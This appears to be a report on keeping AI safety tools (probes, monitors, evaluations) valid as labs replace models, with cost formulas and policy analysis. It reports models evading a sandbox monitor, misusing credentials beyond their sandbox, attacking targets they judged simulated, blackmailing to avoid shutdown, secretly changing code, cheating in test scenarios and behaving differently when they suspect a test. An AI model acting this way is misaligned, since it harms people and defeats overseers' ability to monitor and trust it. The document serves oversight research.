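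Withholding some test problems from developers provides a partial check on whether leaks inflate scores. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 and 11 of the 20. If leaked problems had been driving the score, the model would probably have done better on the 28. With so few problems, the difference isn't statistically significant, and the comparison could detect only a large leak.

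For new tests, OpenAI recommends protecting published files with passwords and filtering training data for canary strings, unusual character sequences that mark a document as test material. It also recommends moving to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed some contamination too, though no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Changed software and tools

A model's score depends on the software around it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a recent example from a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a version that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

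Both scores are for the same weights, so a team that had tested a successor only with the standard software would have underestimated it badly. On a test of dangerous abilities, that mistake could lead the team to release a model with too few safeguards.

Updating evaluation software makes old scores no longer comparable with new ones. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI warns that it significantly upgraded its software for the benchmark in February 2026. A chart in the Sonnet 5 system card marks results from older software with a dagger. Without such notes, a reader would credit the whole rise in scores to the models.

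To separate the effect of the new model from that of new software, the lab can rerun the old model with the new software. Suppose the old model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks with the old software, and the successor solves 50% with the new. If the old model reaches 40% with the new software, only 10 of the 30 percentage points gained come from the change of model. This test requires a working copy of the old model, which is another reason not to delete it too soon.

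Some changes matter less. For ExploitBench, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours, and in one version also prompted the model to continue whenever it gave up early. With that prompting, Sonnet 5's average rose only from 3.96 to 4.18 of 16 steps. But preserving the model's reasoning had made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody could have known in advance that prompting would make so little difference on ExploitBench.

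### Models that suspect a test

Newer models more often classify their situation as a test, and may then behave differently than they would with real users. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees this in its own models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic considers the effect on the model's behaviour modest so far.

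Suspicion seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse in the AISI incident. AISI researchers rebuilt the exercise to study it, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, gave invalid grounds for thinking so, and attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Something similar had happened in the four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. All four happened in tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

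Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believed nothing was real. This seems right, because a model can also believe this when the situation is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, since it may behave worse when it doesn't.

Suspicion is hard to count, and the published figures measure different things. AISI's December 2026 figure for Mythos 5.2 is 96%. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that this is the share of episodes in one pre-release test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. It may have decided that the situation was real. The figure doesn't measure how often suspicion changed the model's behavior, and it doesn't cover ordinary use, where a model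 might also sometimes wonder whether it is being evaluated.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model, 43%, measures something narrower. In its automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the system card includes almost nothing about which way those choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the other results up or down.

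### One sandbox test on three models

In November 2026 the news site Help Net Security reported results from an Anthropic test of how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models.

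The difference between the last two numbers isn't meaningful, because sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.8 points even with 1,000 scenarios per model. The fall from 39% is much too large to be noise, so the newer models clearly behave better in this test. It is harder to tell whether they would also behave better outside it.

A rough calculation helps. Suppose suspicion kept Mythos 5.2 inside the sandbox in a share s of the scenarios, and that all its violations came from the rest. Its rate of violations in the unsuspicious scenarios would then be

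3.1% / (1 − s).

If s were 43%, as in Anthropic's audit, the rate would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. For suspicion to explain the whole fall, s would have to be about 92%. AISI's 96% is higher, but it includes every episode in which the model considered the question, regardless of what it concluded or did next.

So the most likely reading is that most of the improvement is real. I would be a mistake to lean on the 5.4%, though.

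The 43% comes from a different test, the readings may miss some of the model's awareness, and the scenarios that made the model suspicious may also have been the most tempting. The old figure of 39% is uncertain too. If Mythos 5 often assumed its surroundings were simulated, as it did in AISI's exercise, some of that 39% may reflect the assumption.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The two explanations are improved training and awareness of the test.

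The 3.1% is also weak evidence of what the model could do if it tried. AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A successor can be less inclined to leave its sandbox but much better at leaving it unnoticed, so the 3.1% does not justify relaxing containment, even though the result is sound.

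To tell whether a low violation rate comes from training or from the model suspecting a test, a team could run each scenario in several versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If violations rise as the scenarios become more realistic, the reported rate is too low. The team could also use a steering vector to suppress the model's representation of being in a test, provided it checks that the vector doesn't disrupt the model in other ways.

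### Tests that last longer

A fixed list of scenarios can leak, saturate or become recognisable. A scenario generator lasts longer because the team can keep using it to make new scenarios. For the sandbox test, the generator might combine ten kinds of job, ten obstacles and ten forbidden shortcuts, which gives 1,000 scenarios before anyone varies the wording. The team can then test the old model and the successor on different samples from the same generator, which neither model has seen before. However, if a language model writes the scenarios, they may share a style that the successor learns to recognise.

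In an automated audit, one model plays the user and the environment, adapts to what the tested model does, and looks for misbehaviour, while another grades the transcripts. OpenAI uses auditing agents alongside fixed tests, and Anthropic uses its automated audit to compare models across releases. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date on that audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

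If the lab upgrades the model behind an automated auditor, the new auditor may find faults that the old one missed, making the successor look worse than the old model even if it isn't. Running the new auditor on the old model shows how much of the change in results comes from the auditor.

Realistic tests also seem to last longer. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic addressed test awareness mainly by auditing the model in real sandboxes and company code, starting from actual sessions that had offered good opportunities for sabotage. Such sessions contain fewer of the inconsistencies that reveal a test, and the lab gets new sessions every day.

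Shared suites have a different advantage in that one organisation runs the same test on many companies' models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If every company's new models improved at once, the test might be at fault. But 25 scenarios are few enough for a developer to train against, even by accident, so a public suite of this size will need new scenarios regularly.

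Even a good set of scenarios covers only the failures that somebody thought of. A year after reporting that models would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues added four new kinds of failure, including secretly changing code and mislabelling transcripts. A successor that had stopped blackmailing people would have passed the old set even if it failed in these new ways. The software for running tests may well outlast any of the scenarios. In June 2026, AISI released more of this software, building on its public toolkit Inspect.

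### What European rules and company policies require

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps providers who sign it show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter allows lighter testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must compare the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons.

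The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable outcome. The provider must know enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider can't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
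2. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, access or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. It then does not need the independent external evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

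Most flagship successors will fail the second condition because they are more capable than the models they replace. The exemption suits smaller models and minor updates better. It matters that the code asks for up-to-date benchmarks, because two models that both score 98% on a saturated benchmark may differ greatly, which would make the condition nearly worthless. The third condition depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that hasn't tested the new model's behaviour won't know of any difference.

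Companies set their own policies on when a new model needs a new risk analysis. According to the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic must currently publish an analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An earlier version of its policy used numerical thresholds, either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related methods.

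The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. Its examples include releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and small updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

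These triggers depend mostly on capability, which is reasonable for catastrophic misuse but fits the other artifacts badly. A successor from a new pretraining run could be no more capable than the old model and still make every probe useless. A lab therefore needs a separate trigger for its monitors, based on what changed in training.

Broad wording such as "significantly more capable" also makes it hard to tell when small steps have added up to a large one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. If each of five releases is 10% more capable than the one before, the last is 61% more capable than the starting point, though no single step looks significant. Comparing each release with the last model that had a full assessment would reveal the cumulative increase.

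### A system card that relies on earlier models

The Sonnet 5 card shows how a lab reuses results. Sonnet 5 is a mid-sized model, less capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic ran automated tests for biological risk on several versions of it, including one without safety training, and used the highest scores. Anthropic left out expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. For automated AI research, it ran no new staff survey and concluded that its findings about Mythos 5 "carry over directly".

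For AI research, the argument is that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold and Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability, so Sonnet 5 had not crossed it either. This is about the safest way to reuse an old result, provided that the tests measured both models' full ability and the original judgement about Mythos 5 was right.

The original judgement is now less certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sonnet 5 is weaker than those models, so this doesn't show that it crossed the threshold, but it removes part of the reason for saying that it hadn't.

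The argument about new biological weapons is a little looser. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion it had reached for that model. But Sonnet 5 outscored Opus 4.8 in some conditions on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells assemble. A new model judged comparable to an old one could still be better at the step that matters, though Sonnet 5's overall scores were below those of Mythos 5.

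Alignment doesn't follow from capability in this way, so Anthropic was right to test it again. Sonnet 5 fell short of the larger, more capable models on alignment, and Google's smaller model cheated far more than its larger one in Gray Swan's scenarios. A lab can argue that a weaker model is less able to do harm, but it can't assume that it is as well behaved.

The Sonnet 5 card's overall rating of alignment risk relies on the card for Opus 4.8 and on an April 2026 risk update for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing that update, Anthropic clarified that some of its passages cover only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. A reader who starts with the Sonnet 5 card could easily miss this restriction.

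The Sonnet 5 card rated the risk "very low", but Anthropic raised the inherited rating to "low" after the summer's incidents. When a conclusion at the start of such a chain changes, somebody has to find every later document that relied on it.

### When a safety argument carries forward

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly relies on experience with the company's earlier models, claiming that it makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report lists two limitations that bear on this claim: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and awareness of tests might be more common than the company believes.

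METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

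The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing. If METR is right that the risk was low because of the model's limits, the conclusion applies to a successor only while the successor has similar limits. Good evidence of alignment or strong monitoring might carry over to a more capable model, at least in part, but an argument based on the model's weakness can't. The sandbox results suggest that one of those limits, the model's inability to escape unnoticed, is already shifting.

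A lab can write such limits into the argument from the start. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and ended with the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. To make the analysis easier to reuse, Anthropic left out most evidence gathered after Opus 4's release, since a new model wouldn't have such evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so those two needed their own argument.

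## Dividing a safety budget between tools that last and tools that do not

Each time a lab replaces its model, it has to pay again for its safety tools, whether it checks the old ones, repairs them or builds new ones. A simple formula shows which option costs least. For one tool and one replacement, let

- B be the cost of building the tool from scratch,
- c the cost of checking the old one on the successor,
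- r the cost of repairing it if it has failed,
- s the chance that it still works,
- d the chance that the check catches a failure,
- L the loss from a failure that nobody notices.

Rebuilding costs B. The expected cost of reuse is

c + (1 − s)r + (1 − s)(1 − d)L.

The last term is the chance that the tool fails and the check misses the failure, multiplied by the damage. The formula includes the cost of a repair even in that case, on the assumption that the team eventually finds the failure.

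In this example, which uses invented units, a probe has B = 100, c = 5, r = 20, s = 0.55 and d = 0.9. Before counting missed failures, reuse costs 5 + 0.45 × 20 = 14. The chance of a missed failure is 0.45 × 0.1 = 4.5%, so rebuilding is cheaper only when L, the loss from a missed failure, exceeds (100 − 14)/0.045, or about 1,900. That is about 19 times the cost of building the probe.

This assumes that a rebuilt tool never fails unnoticed, which makes rebuilding look better than it is. If the team also checks the new probe, and the probe has a 5% chance of being faulty, rebuilding costs 106 + 0.005L and the break-even loss rises to 2,300.

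When a silent failure would be very costly, a second check usually helps more than a rebuild. If that check costs another 5 units and catches 90% of the failures the first misses, the chance of a missed failure falls to 0.45%, and rebuilding becomes cheaper only when L, the cost of a silent failure, exceeds 18,000. But the two checks have to make different mistakes, so it is best to pair a count of false alarms with a test on labelled harmful prompts.

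By the same formula, if a failed tool can't be repaired, so that r = B, reuse is cheaper than rebuilding whenever s is greater than c/B (again ignoring missed failures), which is 5% in the example. A check is therefore worth paying for even when the tool will probably fail. The main case for skipping it is a probe, SAE or steering vector after a new pretraining run, where s is close to zero without a learned map.

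### Which values have evidence behind them

The chance of survival has the most evidence, although that evidence comes from small open models. The table uses Duan's results for probes and keeps the other costs, which are invented, the same.

| Successor | s | Reuse cost before missed failures | Break-even L if d = 0.9 | Break-even L if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 0.98 | 5.4 | 47,300 | 9,460 |
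| Fine-tuned, failure means AUC below 0.70 | 0.86 | 7.8 | 6,600 | 1,300 |
| Fine-tuned, failure means AUC down by 0.05 | 0.55 | 14 | 1,900 | 380 |
| Newly pretrained, if a repair still costs 20 | 0 | 25 | 750 | 150 |

The two rows for fine-tuning describe the same experiments, so the definition of failure matters about as much as the update. The exact cut-off for a large drop matters less. Duan tried cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, and at every one, each kind of fine-tune caused a large drop in more than 35% of cases.

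A team that needs detection at a low false-positive rate should probably assume a lower s. Across all of Duan's updates, including the nearly harmless quantized ones, the median AUC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is noisy because each test set had at most 150 negative examples.

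The same probes tended to fail repeatedly, although the formula treats survival as a matter of chance. Duan found a 98% overlap between the failures after a LoRA fine-tune and those after merging the adapter, which is unsurprising because the weights are nearly the same. The failures after QLoRA, which involved separate training, still overlapped with them by about 74%. A team that records which of its tools failed last time can therefore give each one its own s and spend more on checking those that have failed before.

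The values of d and s must refer to the same kind of failure. For a frozen threshold, Shire and Kim's results give s = 0.39, with d = 0.92 for their estimated-rate check and 0.02 for an AUC check. With the invented costs, the break-even loss is about 1,700 for the first check and 140 for the second. So d = 0.9 is reasonable for a probe's threshold if the team checks the estimated rate rather than the AUC. For system prompts, reward models and evaluations, any value of d is a guess.

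Repair costs vary by tool. Duan repaired every damaged probe in one set of tests without new labels, which supports setting r well below B for probes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues saved only 30 to 50% of the training compute by starting from a transferred SAE, which would put r between 50 and 70 if compute were the only cost.

Checking may cost more over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a dangerous-capability test cost 30 units instead of 5 and caught 70% of failures instead of 90%, the break-even loss would fall from 1,900 to about 450.

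L is a guess for every tool. One way to estimate it is to multiply the chance of a serious incident while the tool is broken by the damage the incident would do. A 1% chance of an incident that does 100,000 units of damage gives an L of 1,000. If a text classifier would catch most of what a broken probe misses, the probe's L is lower.

Almost every term in this calculation lacks public data on what labs spend. The published papers give only fragments, such as the payouts of one red-teaming programme or the compute for a set of SAEs. They don't report how many staff hours go into rechecking tools after a release, how much of the safety budget goes on maintenance, or how many tools turned out to be stale. Only a lab could fill in most of the formula, using its own records.

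### How often labs replaced their models in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list 13 days in 2026, up to 9 November, on which the company launched a new model, compared with six in all of 2025. One of the 13 days was for an invitation-only preview.

| Line | Launches in 2026 | Days since the previous launch in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 5 Feb, 16 Apr, 28 May, 24 Jul, 22 Sep | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
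| Sonnet | 17 Feb, 30 Jun, 28 Sep | 141, 133, 90 |
| Mythos and Fable | 7 Apr (preview), 9 Jun, 1 Sep, 9 Nov | first launch, 63, 84, 69 |
| Haiku | 7 Oct | 357 |

For a team that maintains tools for a single line, the gaps between replacements matter more than the total. A team responsible for Opus went through five replacements in the year, about two months apart. At the invented prices, keeping one probe working through all five would have cost 70 units, and rebuilding it each time 500. For Haiku, the figures are 14 and 100.

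OpenAI's pace looks similar. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* (2026), a post on its developer forum, announced three models for 9 July. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists a cybersecurity version on 7 August, and *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), an Arabic edition of its release notes, dates GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. OpenAI's index of releases also includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6.2 in November, that makes at least seven launches in under five months.

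Companies that rent these models can replace them less often. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and the earliest retirement date for most current models is a year after launch. A company could therefore have used Opus 4.5 from November 2025 until September, then moved straight to Opus 5.5.

Skipping versions replaces five small changes with one large one. If a tool had an independent 55% chance of surviving each step, it would have only a 5% chance of surviving all five. The single move would then cost 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 units, still much less than the 70 units for five separate moves. The saving would shrink if the larger change made repairs more expensive. The company would also have spent ten months on an older model with safety faults that later versions may have fixed.

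### Paying for things that last

Labelled prompts, written specifications, test generators and retraining pipelines survive almost any change of model, so some people would say a lab should fund them first. The arithmetic supports that priority, at least where replacements are frequent.

Suppose a team has ten tools and faces five model replacements a year. If reuse costs 14 units per tool at each replacement, the team spends 700 units a year. It could spend 200 units on a pipeline that reruns the stored prompts on every new model and refits the tools that fail. If this halved both c and r, each replacement would cost 70 units instead of 140, and the savings would cover the cost of the pipeline by the third replacement. A team with one replacement a year would recover that cost in the third year.

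In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord made a more general case for this kind of spending, long before labs had such tools. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Work aimed at a distant problem might address the wrong risk, somebody else might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that doing specific research early is worth less than a tenth of doing it later.

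Ord also gives reasons to do some kinds of work early: course setting, because a change of direction brings more benefit the sooner it comes; self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep; and growth, where an hour's work now produces many hours of work later. General-purpose resources are also less vulnerable to nearsightedness, because people can still use them if the problem turns out differently than expected. A retraining pipeline is a good example of self-improvement, and a collection of labelled prompts is a fairly general resource.

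However, the "little upkeep" condition is hard to meet. Anthropic's interface changed repeatedly during 2026 in ways that would break evaluation software. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, a request that forces the model to call a particular tool returns an error, so a grader that relied on forced tool calls for its verdicts would need rewriting. The interface version of 21 October removed the temperature setting, which many testers set to 0 to make answers more repeatable. But these failures are obvious, so d is close to 1.

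The more serious objection is that a dataset doesn't protect anyone until somebody builds a tool from it. A lab could spend its whole budget on excellent prompts and pipelines and still release a model with no working monitor. Durable inputs can also cover the wrong risks. A thousand labelled requests about explosives won't help much if the successor's new ability is breaking into computer networks.

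### Paying for tools that fit only the current model

A probe that works for two months can still be worth building, because people can misuse the current model in that time. If Opus releases are 57 days apart, a tool that costs 100 units and stops working when its model is replaced must prevent about 12 units of harm a week to break even. If releases were four weeks apart, it would have to prevent 25 units a week.

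Ord's argument supports this view more than it might seem to. Writing in 2014 about risks that surveyed experts placed 25 to 35 years away, Ord concluded that direct work on a problem becomes comparatively more valuable as the problem gets closer. A team whose next model arrives in eight weeks already knows a lot about that model, because the team knows what the current model does wrong and may have an early checkpoint of the new one. Ord's suggested discount of nine tenths or more for early work shouldn't apply to a problem this close.

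Labs can also learn lasting methods from building short-lived tools. Anthropic's first text classifiers were useless as a product, but the same method led to the ones it deployed. Ord allows for this too, saying that one reason to do some specialist research early is to learn which parts of a risk to focus on.

A team that fits its fourth refusal probe by the same recipe as the first three gets protection but learns very little. If a team justifies a tool by what it will learn from it, it should be able to say beforehand what question the tool will help answer. For example, it could test whether a probe survives fine-tuning better when it averages over the whole prompt than when it reads only the last token, which would resolve part of the disagreement between Duan and Shire and Kim. The team also has to record the result, even if the tool fails.

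### Waiting until AI can do the work

If AI will soon write and test monitors for a fraction of today's price, a lab might do better to wait before building more of them. The best evidence for fast change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

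*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR reached this figure and how uncertain it is. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

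Some forecasters expect much more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

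METR's figure measures how fast models improve on tasks with clear answers, not what safety work costs. Much of the work on a safety tool lacks clear answers, such as deciding what counts as harmful or attacking the finished system. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding raises output by less than one might expect when other steps are the bottleneck, although others at METR disagree with the analysis. If half the time spent on a classifier goes to coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster, the total time falls by about 44%. Even instant coding would only cut it in half.

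The same speed-up can also make tools outdated sooner. If each rebuild costs half as much but the number of releases doubles, the annual cost of rebuilding stays the same. This may be close to what happened at Anthropic, where launch days more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, though part of the increase came from the new Mythos and Fable models.

Even if prices fall quickly, a tool that is worth building for the current model alone is worth building now. Suppose the price of a 100-unit tool halves every year. Over the 57 days between two Opus releases it falls to about 90, so waiting for the next release saves about 10 units. That is worthwhile only if the tool would have prevented less than about 1.3 units of harm a week in the meantime. If the price fell to 10 within six months, the threshold for waiting that long would be about 3.5 units a week. A tool that justifies its full price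 within a single release has to prevent at least 12 units a week, which is well above both thresholds.

The argument for waiting is stronger for large projects that pay off slowly, such as carefully labelling every feature in a million-feature SAE. It therefore conflicts more with the advice to fund things that last than with the advice to guard the current model. A sensible compromise is to do the parts of a durable project now that people need to do anyway, such as defining harm and creating a small set of trusted labels, and to leave most of the labelling until a better model can help.

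A lab can't wait for AI to do some of the work, because it needs that work done before it can trust AI with the rest. For example, a team that plans to have the successor write its monitors must first have a way to tell whether the successor writes them honestly. Ord calls this kind of constraint serial depth, meaning that each stage must be complete before the next begins. Ord is less certain of this consideration than of the others, and notes that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. But even a few weeks of work that must be done in sequence matters to a lab that replaces its models every two months.

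Nobody knows which forecast is right, so it would be unwise to stake the whole budget on one. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about when AI will transform the world, recommends thinking about the whole portfolio of work. Applied to a lab's tools, that suggests this order of spending:

1. checks for everything already in use, because they cost little and show where the rest of the money should go;
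2. repairs or new tools for the current model wherever L is high;
3. pipelines and shared data that lower the cost of the next few replacements;
4. slow projects that AI may soon do more cheaply.

### A plan for one replacement

The work needs to start before the successor is final. Each tool should have one named owner who decides whether to keep, repair, rebuild or retire it, and can spend money on it without asking for a new budget. Someone else should run the final check, since the person who built a tool has an interest in its passing.

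Before training ends, the team finds out whether the successor started from the old weights, which stages of post-training changed, and whether there is a new tokenizer or chat format. The answers largely determine the budget. Suppose six of the team's ten tools depend on activations. If the successor is a fine-tune, the team expects to spend about 140 units in total. If it comes from a new pretraining run, the team may have to rebuild all six for 600 units and also check the other four.

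This is also the time to save what the repairs will need from the old model: its activations on trusted prompts, its answers, the probabilities it gave them, and its scores on each evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost and complexity of keeping old models available force the company to retire them, but it has committed to preserving their weights. A lab that keeps the weights can rerun the old model later, but its customers' requests to a retired model fail, so they need to save the model's answers before the notice period ends.

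If a late checkpoint is available, the team can do a trial run on it to find out which scripts crash and which tools need new labels. The results won't be final, but labelling can start while training continues.

Before release, the team first runs the checks that take almost no work, such as whether each tool still produces a score at all. It then checks the tools in descending order of the expected loss from a missed failure, (1 − s)(1 − d)L. A tool with a low survival rate can wait if little is at stake, and so can an important tool that almost certainly still works on a quantized successor.

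The lab should decide in advance which failures would delay the release, because deciding fairly is much harder the day before a launch. If an essential probe isn't ready, a text classifier can stand in for it for a few weeks.

The team should also keep some money in reserve. With ten tools that each have a 45% chance of failing, it should expect four or five failures. A reserve of 190 units for the whole replacement pays for all ten checks and up to seven repairs, which would be enough 97% of the time if the failures were independent. The failures may not be independent, since a change to the chat format could break several tools at once. The team should keep a separate sum for problems that appear only with real users.

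Real traffic differs from stored prompts, so the team recounts false alarms in the first week after release and resets thresholds where necessary. It repeats the checks when the lab changes the model's system prompt, tools or serving software, even if the model's name stays the same. Red-teamers also attack the complete system after release, and the team spends the rest of the reserve on the faults they find.

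Finally, each person records how much of the budget the check and any repair used, whether the tool had survived, and whether a failure came to light that the check had missed. Such missed failures rarely come to light, so estimating d from them alone would take years. The team can speed this up by running its checks on older updates that it knows broke a tool and counting how many they catch. After a few releases, it can replace most of the invented numbers in the formula with its own measurements.
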